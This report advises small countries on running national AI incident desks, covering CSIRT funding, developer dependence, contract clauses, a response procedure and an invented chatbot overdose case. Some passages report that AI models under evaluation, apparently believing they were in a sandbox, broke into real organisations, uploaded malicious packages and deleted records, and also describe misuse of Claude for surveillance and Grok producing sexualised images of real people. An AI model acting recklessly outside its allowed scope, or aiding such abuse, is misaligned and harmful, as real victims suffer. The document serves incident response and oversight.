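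Togo made its foreign supplier a part-owner of the company that runs its national computer emergency response team. The national cybersecurity agency delegates this service to the company, a joint venture called Cyber Defense Africa, according to CERT.tg. The state holds 68% of the shares and Asseco Data Systems, a Polish software company, holds 32%, according to Cyber Defense Africa's *Togo and Poland sign an agreement to launch Africa Drone Company* (2026). Five of the seven board members represent the state.

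Togo is formally in control, but most of the money and knowledge came through Asseco. CERT.tg put the investment at about €14 million. Under the contract, Asseco was to receive more than €10 million of that for a strategy, equipment and training, according to the Polish outlet Altair. The venture's chief executive, Simon Melchior, had previously set up Asseco's Nigerian subsidiary, according to Cyber Defense Africa. The €14 million would fund more than 60 years of the eight-person team in the earlier budget, although Togo also got a centre that monitors critical networks day and night.

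Asseco argues that Togo lacked the skills and resources before the project and that local experts now have them. Asseco is judging its own work, but the claim is plausible. One of the ten specialists who advised Hountomey and colleagues came from the Togolese team, so at least some of the expertise is now in Lomé.

Conflicts of interest may be a harder problem. A diagram in ITU (2023) separates the non-profit response team from a monitoring centre that sells its services. The paid work can support the free work, but a company reporting an incident may be a customer of the centre or of one of its rivals. In May 2026 Togo also put the venture in charge of a new drone manufacturer. A bank might hesitate to report a faulty model to a company with that many lines of business.

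A country that copies Togo should settle in the shareholder agreement who keeps the software, the records and the staff if the partner leaves. It is unclear whether Togo's agreement covers this.

### Buying tools or maintaining free ones

According to Bills and colleagues, some national teams followed advice to buy proprietary tools, then could not adapt them quickly and usually had to pay extra for changes. Teams that rely on open-source tools can change them freely, but they warn others against spending too much time on maintenance, especially when the same people also handle cases. A few teams that could afford commercial products spent the money on good analysts instead, and found that creative staff got more out of free software.

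Suppose the eight-person team can either pay $15,000 a year for a commercial case-management program or use a free one that takes an analyst two days a week to maintain. The licence would use up half the tools budget, and the team would probably have to pay for it in dollars. Maintaining the free program would use about $7,200 of the analyst's salary and 5% of the team's time, or 10% on a four-person desk. The free program is cheaper, but the team could lose that advantage if the analyst resigns and nobody else understands the software.

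Suppliers can also start charging for software that was free. The makers of TheHive, a case-management program popular with response teams, released its fifth version in 2022 under a commercial licence and stopped maintaining the open-source version.

Bills and colleagues found wide agreement that commercial products are better for one job, copying and examining digital evidence. The common commercial forensic tools prevent mistakes, make results easier to share and produce what the police need. An analyst who alters a suspect's disk while copying it can ruin a prosecution, which would outweigh any saving on licences. Some organisations with their own commercial tools also distrusted a national team that had none.

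An AI desk needs less of this equipment. An analyst needs the operator's records and a free statistics program to check whether a fraud model treats two districts differently. The desk can borrow the CSIRT's forensic tools for the rare case that may end in a criminal trial.

### Free data that can stop

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the internet every day for infected and badly protected machines and sends free reports to the people responsible for them. In early 2020 it was sending them to 107 national CSIRTs. Then its main sponsor, the American network company Cisco, said it would end its support and gave Shadowserver until late May to move its servers out of Cisco's data centre. Shadowserver appealed for $400,000 to move and another $1.7 million to get through the year. Other companies stepped in, including Trend Micro, which promised $600,000 over three years.

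The $2.1 million comes to about $20,000 for each of the 107 teams, roughly what the eight-person budget allows for one analyst's salary and training. No poor country could have produced the same data alone for that price. Cisco made its decision for its own reasons, though, and the teams had no say in it. Most could not have spared the $20,000.

Five years later, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list faced a similar threat. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so people can tell when a warning from Japan and a fix from a German company concern the same flaw. The list gained about 40,000 entries in 2024. The American non-profit MITRE runs it with US government money, and on 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day. The US cybersecurity agency then extended the contract by eleven months. In May 2025, ENISA launched its own vulnerability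 database.

Both services survived, probably because rich countries and large companies needed them too. A service that only poor countries used would be less likely to be rescued. An AI desk that relies on the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor should regularly save a copy of the entries it uses.

### What an AI developer controls

Organisations that use cloud services have already given up some control over their software, and those that use AI give up more. Most of the strongest models run only on computers that the developer or a large cloud company controls. The developer keeps records that an investigator may need, and it can replace the model with a new version or close the customer's account.

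*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an arrangement for business customers that combines automatic checks for misuse with "zero data retention". This protects the privacy of a hospital's patients or a bank's borrowers. But if the hospital or bank has not kept its own copy of the records, an investigator who arrives a month later may find nothing to examine.

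When an AI developer closes an account to stop misuse, it can harm the account's legitimate owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole a company's access key for AI services and used it for about three weeks to attack others. It also describes a lone activist who ran an entire month-long campaign on stolen keys. The attacks appeared to come from the keys' owners. If thieves used a mobile-money company's key this way, the developer might cut off the company, and its customers would lose the service.

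A developer also sees things that no national team can. Several of the cases in the report concern countries in Africa and Asia.

| Place | What Anthropic found | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|
| North Africa | Russian-speaking spies took more than 300,000 identity records and data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority | Not stated |
| Mali | A consultant designed a mass surveillance platform for the state intelligence service | Not stated |
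| Central African Republic | A Russian-run operation wrote propaganda for a local radio station | A tip from the research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner |
| Kenya | One user produced batches of 50 posts praising a minister and attacking the opposition | A tip from OpenAI |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | A French advertising agency published 318 slanted articles on fake news sites | Its own investigations in the region |
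| Malaysia | A Turkish company ran about 1,000 fake accounts and fabricated files on an opposition politician | Its own detection systems |
| Bangladesh | One person used 29 accounts to write false stories for rural voters | Its own investigations |

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It did not say whether the North African authority or its national CSIRT had heard about the theft. It also did not name the country, so the teams in Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia each have a reason to ask whether theirs was the one affected.

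The first office to receive a warning may also fail to pass it on. In South Africa, banks and government branches share threat information informally, but systematic sharing is slow, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026).

Developers sometimes have good reason not to tell a government about misuse of their models. In Mali, the consultant's client was the state itself. The platform, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a file on any phone number without the court order that Malian law requires. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes similar work for authorities in China and Iran. In Malaysia, the operators asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account and sought a contract with the communications regulator, though Anthropic found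 no sign that they got it. A developer that briefed an office close to the people behind such an operation might be warning them. An AI desk that can show its independence from the security services is therefore more likely to hear from developers.

### How long victims waited to hear

In 2026, AI models that developers were testing broke into real organisations. These cases show how quickly a developer warns people when it is itself at fault.

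| Developer and victims | Break-in | Developer made the link | Victims heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Around 11 July | 20 July | 20–21 July |
| Anthropic: three unnamed organisations | From April | 24 July | Two on 27 July, one after 30 July |
| Anthropic: a further incident | January | August | By September |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without outside help. It published an account on 16 July and went to the police knowing only that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day without realising that its own models were responsible. OpenAI worked this out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to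 cancel some stolen passwords and keys and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The main model responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so no victim could have named it in an incident report.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models believed, or said they believed, that they were in a sealed simulation, but an error had left them connected to the internet. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one.

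Anthropic found the incidents on a Friday and wrote to the organisations the following Monday. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

The first search also missed a break-in from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. By September it had notified everyone affected.

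Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed within six weeks. In July, it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, it concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It also disclosed that the model that attacked the company with the same name had deleted records, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July. An AI desk should therefore keep a case open after the developer's first explanation and ask again a month or two later.

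Developers can also share a supplier. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company that built Anthropic's tests found that one of the incidents involved several of its customers. If one developer reports an incident during testing, a desk should ask other developers whether they used the same test.

Anthropic deserves credit for looking for these cases and publishing them, since most of the victims would otherwise never have known. But the usual contract terms would not have helped these organisations, because they were targets, whether or not they were also customers. A country can help such victims by being easy to contact. A national CSIRT with a working address could have helped Anthropic reach a local company that did not answer its email. CERT-In has already played this role in India, and the European Union's team, CERT-EU, included the test incidents in a regular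 briefing. An AI desk should send its phone number and email address to every major developer before an incident occurs, and check twice a year that somebody at each company still has them.

### Six ways to get a developer's help

A state whose law cannot reach the developer still has several options. In the table, "deployer" means an organisation that uses an AI system to serve others, such as a bank with a fraud-detection model.

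| Lever | What the state can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on local deployers | Records, a way to work without the model, and a report when things go wrong | Deployers cannot hand over what only the developer holds |
| Procurement clauses | Records, warnings and quick replies for services the state buys | A small buyer may have to accept standard terms |
| Evidence sent to the developer | Closed accounts or a repaired model | The developer decides whether to act |
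| Requests through a country or bloc that can compel the developer | Help from an authority with real powers | The authority does not have to help |
| Market access | A local representative, or a permit the state can withdraw | The developer can leave, and users can get round a ban |
| Open-weight models | Control over the model and its records | No developer watches for misuse or repairs faults |

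Duties on local deployers are the strongest option because a court can enforce them. A central bank could require every mobile-money company to keep its own record of each automated decision and to have staff ready to take over if the model fails. A fraud model that makes a million decisions a day, recorded at 1,000 characters each, would produce about 365 gigabytes of records a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Larger firms will find the rule easier to meet, so it could start with companies above a certain number of customers.

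Sending good evidence to the developer is the cheapest way to influence it, and it has worked in some cases. A tip from INPACT, which also has no legal power over Anthropic, started the investigation that ended with Anthropic removing the account in the Central African Republic. A desk can do the same with a short file containing the dates, the account or product, the harm, and a test that reproduces the fault.

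A request through another government works best when the same fault has also harmed people in that government's country. The European Commission's AI Office has a duty to enforce the EU's law on general-purpose models, but it has no duty to solve a problem in Malawi. If the desk can show that a European bank uses the same model, the office has its own reason to ask questions. Formal requests for legal assistance between states can take months, so they suit prosecutions better than emergencies.

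Threatening to withdraw market access is probably the weakest choice for a small country. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but Iranian officials got in anyway through private networks and foreign phone numbers. Users could get around a small state's ban just as easily, and the state would lose whatever goodwill it had with the developer. India, or a regional bloc acting together, would have more bargaining power.

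### Clauses a ministry could use

Procurement clauses cover only what the state buys, but a regulator can require banks and telephone companies to put the same clauses in their own contracts. The supplier that signs will often be a local reseller. In this sample text, "the desk" means the national AI incident desk.

1. The supplier shall record the time, model version, input and output of every decision or reply, and shall store these records for twelve months on a system that the buyer controls. The buyer shall then delete them unless an investigation is open.
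2. The supplier shall name two people who can stop or change the service, and shall replace either of them within five working days of their leaving.
3. The supplier shall answer questions about a suspected incident within two working days. If lives are at risk, or if more than 100 people cannot reach their money or an essential service, it shall answer within 24 hours. An answer that depends on the developer shall state what the supplier has asked the developer, and when.
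4. The supplier shall notify the buyer and the desk within 72 hours of learning that the service, or a model behind it, has caused an incident affecting the buyer or its customers. If the supplier reports the incident to a foreign authority, it shall send the desk the same facts on the same day.
5. The supplier shall give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, and shall let the buyer return to the earlier version for 60 days afterwards.
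6. The supplier shall telephone the buyer before it closes or suspends the account, except where a delay would endanger people.
7. Nothing in this contract prevents the buyer from giving records to the desk or to a court.
8. The buyer may withhold a tenth of the yearly fee each time the supplier breaks one of these terms.

The figures are based on experience where possible. India's 180-day rule for keeping logs would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident. Even logs from 31 January would have expired on 30 July, before Anthropic found the incident in August. The 72 hours match the time Anthropic took to write to the organisations, over a weekend. The two working days come from the SIM3 standard for response teams answering their peers.

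A local reseller can agree to the clauses on records, contacts and sharing without anyone else's approval, because they depend only on how it sets up the service. The clause on model changes will be the hardest for it to accept, because the developer decides when to retire old versions. A buyer that has to drop a clause should drop that one and run its own test on the first day of each new version.

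The record-keeping clause also creates a risk, because a year of every customer's transactions would attract thieves, and a government like Mali's could use it to spy. The Malian consultant set the platform to keep surveillance files indefinitely. The deletion rule therefore matters as much as the storage requirement, and the law should let the desk see records only for a named case.

Few ministries can make a large AI company change its contract, but several acting together might, and so might a lender. Borrowers could ask the World Bank to include clauses like these in its planned requirements for digital financing.

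### Running the model at home

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, because its developer publishes the values it learned in training, called weights. No foreign company can then close the account, change the version without warning or lose the records. An investigator can also put the same question to exactly the same model a year after the incident, which few hosted services allow.

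Like other free software, an open-weight model needs suitable computers and somebody to look after them, and the only person available may be the analyst who already maintains the open-source tools. The country also takes on work that the developer does for a hosted model. If a hosted model gives dangerous advice on medicine doses, the developer can correct it for every hospital at once. With an open-weight model, the desk has to find each hospital that runs a copy and persuade it to install a replacement. The desk can prepare by asking deployers once a year which model and version they use.

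Mali's surveillance platform is the clearest example of an AI developer losing the ability to intervene. The consultant designed the software with Claude, but the finished platform runs on local models inside the country, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but not the platform. A government could make the same technical choice for a much better reason, to protect its citizens' data from foreign companies, but nobody outside could intervene if a later government misused the system.

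A reasonable compromise for a country with few technical staff is to use hosted models for ordinary services and keep a smaller open-weight model ready for the few services that must not stop. Staff should switch to the open-weight model for one day every three months to test whether it works.

### Who gets the strongest defensive models

National CSIRTs also depend on AI developers for their own defence. As of May 2026, Anthropic had opened its Mythos model only to a limited group of testers because it feared criminals would misuse it, according to Techzine. It is unclear whether any national team in Africa or the poorer parts of Asia was among them. Developers have reason to limit access, because criminals have tried to reach restricted models by breaking into the AI companies, evaluators and access schemes that can use them. A team that needs the help but lacks secure systems will struggle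 to qualify.

For widely used software, poorer countries benefit from AI security tools even without access to them. In May 2026 Google caught hackers who had used an AI model to find an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Fortune (2026) reports that Google warned the affected company and the police before the hackers did any damage. Google is also testing agents that find and repair flaws in software. A team in Malawi benefits from such repairs when it installs the updates.

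Nobody abroad is checking the code of a national tax portal or a local mobile-money app, so lack of access to a developer's AI model will do the most harm there. AfricaCERT or APCERT could apply for access on behalf of its members and have one well-protected laboratory run the model on code that the national teams send in. A developer would find it easier to vet one laboratory than 30 small teams.

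Until then, open-weight models are the fallback. Hugging Face ended the July attack with help from a Chinese one, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A national team could test several models on its closed cases now, because it will not have time to choose one during an attack.

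## Handling an AI incident from first report to review

An AI desk can do most of the work on an incident before anybody abroad answers a message. It can take the report, reproduce the fault, save the evidence and persuade the deployer to switch the system off, though it may need the developer to explain or repair the fault. A written procedure takes a few days to write and lets the analyst on duty do this while the manager is away. The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked playbooks for AI security incidents third among the field's most cost-effective priorities, though the ranking reflects their opinions rather than measured results.

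### Ten steps

| Step | What the desk does | Foreign help | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log and acknowledge | Fills in the one-page form, then gives the caller a case number and a time for the next call | None | Callers ring twice or go to a newspaper |
| 2. Check that AI is involved | Tries to reproduce the fault and asks the deployer what produced the result | None | Analysts spend a week on a clerk's typing error |
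| 3. Preserve evidence | Saves prompts, outputs, model version and exact times, and asks the deployer to stop deleting records | Only for records the developer alone holds | Nobody can reproduce the fault a week later |
| 4. Judge severity | Assumes the worst harm the evidence allows, then revises | None | A dangerous case waits behind an easy one |
| 5. Contain | Asks the deployer to limit the system, have staff check it or switch it off | None | Harm continues after the desk knows about it |
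| 6. Ask the deployer, then the developer | Sends questions with a test that reproduces the fault | The developer's answer | No reply, or a reply to a different question |
| 7. Warn others | Tells users, other deployers and peer teams | Only for warnings abroad | Another operator reports the same fault weeks later |
| 8. Escalate | Passes the case to a body with more authority, information or reach | Often | The desk sits on a case it cannot solve |
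| 9. Close | Retests the system and tells the caller the result | None | The caller rings to ask what happened |
| 10. Review | Meets within two weeks and corrects the procedure | None | The next case goes wrong in the same way |

Asking a chatbot a question once is not enough to check for a fault, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the fault appears in a share p of the answers, the chance of missing it in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 20%, the chance of missing the fault is 80% after one attempt and 11% after ten.

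A prompt is all the text that goes into the model. Users see only the part they typed, but the deployer's software may have added instructions or extracts from documents, so the analyst should ask the deployer for the whole text. The model version matters because the developer may replace the model before the desk has finished testing it. If the caller has only a phone, a photograph of the screen with the time showing is still useful. The desk should save what it can before the deployer switches anything off, since a shutdown may erase records. But when lives are at risk, the desk should take one screenshot and contain the harm.

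Restricting an AI system to contain an incident can also cause harm, because a village, for example, may have no other source of medical advice at night. The desk should look for the narrowest restriction that works, such as blocking one topic or one language. It usually cannot order even a narrow restriction itself, so it needs the phone numbers of the person at each deployer who can and of the regulator or minister who can overrule a refusal.

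The desk contacts the deployer before the developer because the deployer's own settings may have caused the fault, and because the deployer has a contract with the supplier. In a dangerous case, the desk should write to both on the same day.

The review is the easiest step to skip. GFCE's members found that countries' past security incidents often had no written post-mortem, so the people who came to help had little idea of the threats the team faced. A two-page account of what happened, when, and what the desk would do differently would be enough.

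### A chatbot gives the wrong dose

In this invented case, a health ministry runs a chatbot that answers questions by text message in the official language and four local ones. A local reseller supplies the service, and the model runs on the developer's computers abroad. On Tuesday 6 April 2027, the developer installs a new version that misreads a phrase in one of the local languages. The ministry's leaflet gives the dose of paracetamol syrup for small children as one spoonful every eight hours. The chatbot now often gives it as eight spoonfuls a day, nearly three times as much, a dose that can damage a child's liver over several days.

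The AI desk normally handles only mobile money, but it makes an exception when lives are at risk. It works through the procedure on Thursday 15 April.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | A nurse phones. Two children at her clinic have taken too much syrup, and both mothers had followed the chatbot's advice. |
| 09:16 | An analyst gives the nurse a case number and promises to call back by noon. |
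| 09:30 | A colleague who speaks the language asks the chatbot about the dose ten times and gets seven wrong answers. In the official language, all ten are right. |
| 09:40 | The desk saves the 20 answers with their times, and the nurse sends a photograph of one mother's phone. The reseller agrees to stop deleting records. |
| 09:45 | The desk rates the case as life-threatening and phones the ministry official who can switch the chatbot off. |
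| 10:30 | The reseller switches it off in that language. People who write to it receive the number of a nurse. |
| 11:30 | The desk sends the developer the questions, the wrong answers, the version and the times. |
| 12:00 | The desk calls the nurse back. Clinics and community radio stations receive a warning in the local language. |
| 14:00 | The desk writes to the peer team in a neighbouring country where people speak the same language. |
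| 15:20 | The peer team replies that its health ministry uses the same model and got six wrong answers out of ten. That ministry has switched its chatbot off in the language too. |
| 17:00 | The reseller's records show 620 conversations about the syrup in that language since 6 April. In 430 of them the chatbot gave the wrong dose, to 390 different phones. |

By Friday evening, health workers have reached 312 of the 390 families. They have found 41 children who took too much, six of whom need hospital treatment.

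The chatbot had been sending about 48 wrong answers a day. The reseller stopped them 80 minutes after the nurse's call, without help from abroad. The case can now go in two directions.

| | The developer answers within a day | The developer does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 16 April | At 08:20 an engineer confirms the fault. At 10:40 the developer moves the ministry back to the old version. | The desk has only an automatic acknowledgement and writes again. |
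| Monday 19 April | The ministry switches the language back on after 1,000 test questions. | The desk writes a third time. The reseller has had no answer either. The desk asks the CSIRT in the developer's home country to pass on the file. |
| Monday 26 April | The service runs normally. | The language returns, with fixed answers about doses that a pharmacist and a translator have written. |
| Other countries | The developer finds the same fault at a group of clinics in a third country and warns them. | Nobody warns the clinics. |
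| End of the case | The desk closes it on 30 April with a known cause. | A form letter on 10 May states that the version is no longer in use. The desk closes the case on 14 May with the cause unknown. |

The families in the first country are almost equally safe whether or not the developer replies, because the ministry stopped the chatbot without waiting for a reply. If the ministry had left it running, about 48 more people would have received the wrong dose before Friday's repair. If the developer had also stayed silent, the total would have been about 1,200 by 10 May. The developer's silence mostly harms the clinics in the third country, which the desk has no way of finding.

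A thousand test questions are worthwhile because a small test can't rule out frequent errors. When n tests produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 questions with no errors, the rate could still be 3%, which could mean two wrong doses a day across 69 conversations. After 1,000 questions with no errors, the limit is about one wrong dose every five days. The ministry would be safer using the pharmacist's fixed answers in both versions, and it could have done so before it launched the chatbot.

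Several circumstances make this case easier for the desk to handle. A nurse noticed the pattern, an analyst spoke the language, and anyone with a phone could reproduce the fault. The reseller had also kept its records, as the procurement clauses require. Without those records, the ministry could have warned the public by radio but could not have phoned the 390 families. An incident involving a fraud model is harder to handle, because only the mobile-money company can rerun the model's decisions.

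### When an incident needs an international response

The desk in the example had to decide for itself whether to involve other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common method. It reviews the EU's and California's reporting rules, along with those for epidemics, nuclear accidents, aviation and banking, and reduces 27 possible considerations to eight criteria. An assessor works through these in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should know about it or the affected country needs support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

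| Criterion | Threshold | Data a small team needs | The chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | AI played a part, with high, medium or low confidence | A test that reproduces the fault | Yes, high confidence |
| 2. Scope | No field is excluded | What the system is for | In scope |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction, uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, or a developer unable to control its system | Facts that mostly only developers have | None known |
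| 4. Pattern | A related case within 30, 60 or 90 days | Other teams' cases, with product, version and date | Yes, next door |
| 5. Harm | Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale, in any one category | Medical or financial records | Probably level 4 |
| 6. Spread | Harm in two countries, or spread that needs action abroad | Reports from peer teams | Yes |
| 7. Permanent harm | Permanent damage with consequences in other countries | Follow-up over months | No |
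| 8. Near miss | Narrowly avoided harm of level 4 or 5, from a fault that could affect others | Test results, and who else uses the model | Not reached |

The immediate triggers do not require harm to have happened, because by the time anyone could confirm harm from stolen weights, for instance, it might be too late to prevent more.

Cases count as a pattern only if they occur within a time limit, which depends on what they have in common. The limit is about 30 days for cases with a shared technical cause, such as the same model, and 60 days for systems used in a similar setting. It is 90 days for different models that misbehave in the same way, because that kind of link takes longest to notice. The assessor adds up the harm from all the related cases, so the desk would count the neighbour's patients together with its own.

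On the severity scale from MIT's AI Risk Repository, level 3 is significant harm that requires intervention and level 4 is serious, possibly lasting harm. Two sick children at 09:45 could fit either level. Gomez and colleagues advise starting from the worst outcome consistent with the first report, because a low early rating may rule out responses the team needs later. The desk should therefore choose level 4, which is enough to escalate.

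If a doctor later lowered the rating to level 3, the case would still qualify under the sixth criterion, because the fault was reaching other countries through a shared model and only the developer could stop it everywhere. The criterion does not require confirmed harm in two countries. At 15:20 there was none, since the neighbour had found wrong answers but no sick child. If each country can contain a cross-border fault alone, the fault leads only to an alert, unless the harm is irreversible.

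The two versions of the case also show a weakness in the escalation rule. Level 4 harm still leads to "escalate" after the helpful developer has restored the old version and warned its other customers, when other governments have little left to do. A four-person desk that followed the rule literally would write to foreign governments about every serious AI injury at home. It would do better to send an alert in such cases and escalate fully only when someone abroad has to act.

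Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents and rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". One discard was the reported military use of AI to choose targets, which they excluded as out of scope although their second criterion excludes nothing. They concede that other assessors might judge some cases differently. Checking whether independent teams agree would be a stronger test, and a few neighbouring desks could do it in an afternoon by rating the same ten cases separately.

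Small countries face two more problems. One of the questions about spread is whether the affected country can cope alone, but the written decision rule doesn't use the answer, so a country with two trained analysts would get the same outcome as one with 200. A small team could correct this by treating a "no" as grounds for at least an alert. The proposal also doesn't say who should receive an escalated case, and no international body has that job. Until one does, the desk needs its own list of the peer teams it has agreements with, the CSIRT in the developer's home country, and any authority that can compel the developer.

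Getting the data is the harder problem. Gomez and colleagues found gaps in nearly all ten cases, most often in records that developers hold and are unlikely to share voluntarily. They also think only a central body could link similar behaviour across different companies' models. A small team can still match cases by product and version if it and neighbouring teams record both. For a first attempt, it could use the criteria on cause, harm and spread, and leave the search for wider patterns to others.

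### How Indonesia and Malaysia restricted Grok

One of the ten test cases involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people can use on his social network X. In January 2026, users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Individual images scored low on the severity scale, but the case was still rated "escalate". Gomez and colleagues attribute this result to the combined harm in one passage, and in another to the harm's spread across borders, because the combined harm never reached level 4. They consider it a fault that the scale doesn't take into account whether victims are children.

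Indonesia and Malaysia could not fine or inspect xAI in the United States, but they could make local networks block its chatbot. Malaysia's communications regulator, MCMC, first wrote to demand effective technical safeguards and moderation to prevent images that break Malaysian law, according to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026). In its replies, X relied mainly on users reporting bad images, which MCMC considered insufficient.

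| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Malaysia sends its first notice to X and xAI |
| 7 January | X replies |
| 8 January | Malaysia sends a second notice |
| 9 January | X replies again |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok and asks X for an explanation |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 14 January | X announces new limits on Grok |
| 21 January | Malaysian officials meet X's representatives |
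| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 1 February | Indonesia announces a conditional return |

Malaysia blocked Grok for 12 days and Indonesia for about three weeks. Indonesia was the first country to do so (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). It used a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services (VOI, *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*), so it did not need an AI law. The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January. Trajano (2026) argues in *Grok* that all three countries could move quickly because they had blocked pornography, gambling and illegal sales before. A government without that experience would probably need longer.

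The main change came on 14 January, when X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing and would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal (DW). The announcement came four days after Indonesia's block, but it also followed a worldwide backlash that included bans and warnings from several governments (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*), so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to two Southeast Asian regulators. Singapore did not block Grok. Its regulator was in talks with X and said on 20 January that the platform had already stopped Grok from producing such images (Singapore Law Watch, *S'pore in talks with X*).

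The blocks won both governments a direct response from X. Malaysia got a meeting and X's confirmation that it had taken the required measures, although The Sun Malaysia notes that MCMC did not specify what they were. Indonesia obtained more on paper by waiting nine days longer. On 26 January, three days after Malaysia reopened access, Indonesia's minister was still waiting for X to show that it had complied. X then promised in writing to strengthen technical safeguards, limit some features, tighten its policies and set up incident procedures, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026).

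It is much less clear that the promises worked. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain asked Grok to put clothed photographs of themselves and one another into sexualised poses. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 on 27–28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the same or nearly the same requests. Grok's rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the difference has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so chance could explain it. Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the earlier flood of images, which was a real improvement. The reporters did not test from Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur, where X's country limits may have changed the results.

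Neither government appears to have published its own test before it restored access. Either could have asked a few staff members to repeat the reporters' experiment with their own photographs, which would have taken a day. The clearest lesson for a small desk is to demand a change that somebody can check, and to check it before lifting the restriction.

eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* describes people in both countries still using the chatbot after it was blocked. A block therefore works better as pressure on a company than as protection for victims. A country much smaller than Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people, would do better to act on the same day as its neighbours. Trajano recommends common expectations across Southeast Asia partly because isolated bans can push harmful uses to countries with weaker safeguards.

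### What to count afterwards

A desk can judge its own work with a few figures that it already has in its case records. The invented case would produce these:

| Measure | Definition | Developer answers | Developer does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | From first contact until a person gives the caller a case number | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to contain | From first contact until the harm stops or a person takes over | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
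| Developer requests answered | Share that get a relevant answer within two working days | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Repeat incidents | Same fault in the same system within 90 days of closing | 0 so far | 0 so far |

Time to acknowledge shows whether staff are responding to reports. The desk should report the median and the slowest case, because an average can mislead. If nine callers wait ten minutes and one waits five days, the average is about 12 hours, far from what any of them experienced. Automatic replies should not count, because they could give the desk a perfect score even when it is unstaffed.

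The share of a desk's requests that developers answer mainly reflects how responsive the developers are. A desk can raise the share by writing clearer requests, but if it stays low when the requests are good, the government has evidence that it needs a stronger way to get answers, such as a contract clause or a joint approach with neighbouring countries. The desk should report the number of requests alongside the share, since it could otherwise score well by asking only easy questions. One good or bad year means little when there are few requests. If developers answer three of eight, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 75%.

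Repeat incidents show whether the repair lasted and whether the warnings reached other operators. For example, the OECD's monitor recorded the Grok retests as a separate incident in *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). A national desk should link such a case to the earlier one, because two unconnected entries hide the failure of the first repair. Repeats may also rise for a good reason, when more people learn where to report. The desk can separate the two explanations by retesting each repaired system 30 and 90 days after closing the case.

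Donors and ministries often prefer to count trainings and meetings, which are easy to schedule and whose totals can only rise. GFCE's members concluded that the number of contacts between a project and the team it helps is not useful on its own, and that one-off events often lead to nothing without later support. Counting trained people also leaves out how many have since left. Suppose a project trains four analysts at the start of each year for three years, and a quarter of them leave every year. The final report will list 12 trained analysts, but only about seven will still be there.

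Counting meetings has a similar problem. An official may attend 15 conferences on AI safety without gaining a contact at a developer who answers the phone. The number of contacts who replied when the desk had a case is more useful. Drills are better to count than courses if the desk records its response times, and a maturity score can show that the procedure exists on paper, but neither replaces the results of real cases.

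A team will be tempted to cheat on any measure that decides its budget, for instance by closing difficult cases early. Once or twice a year, somebody outside the desk could phone ten people who reported incidents, including the nurse in the chatbot case, and ask how long they waited, whether the advice helped, and whether the problem came back.
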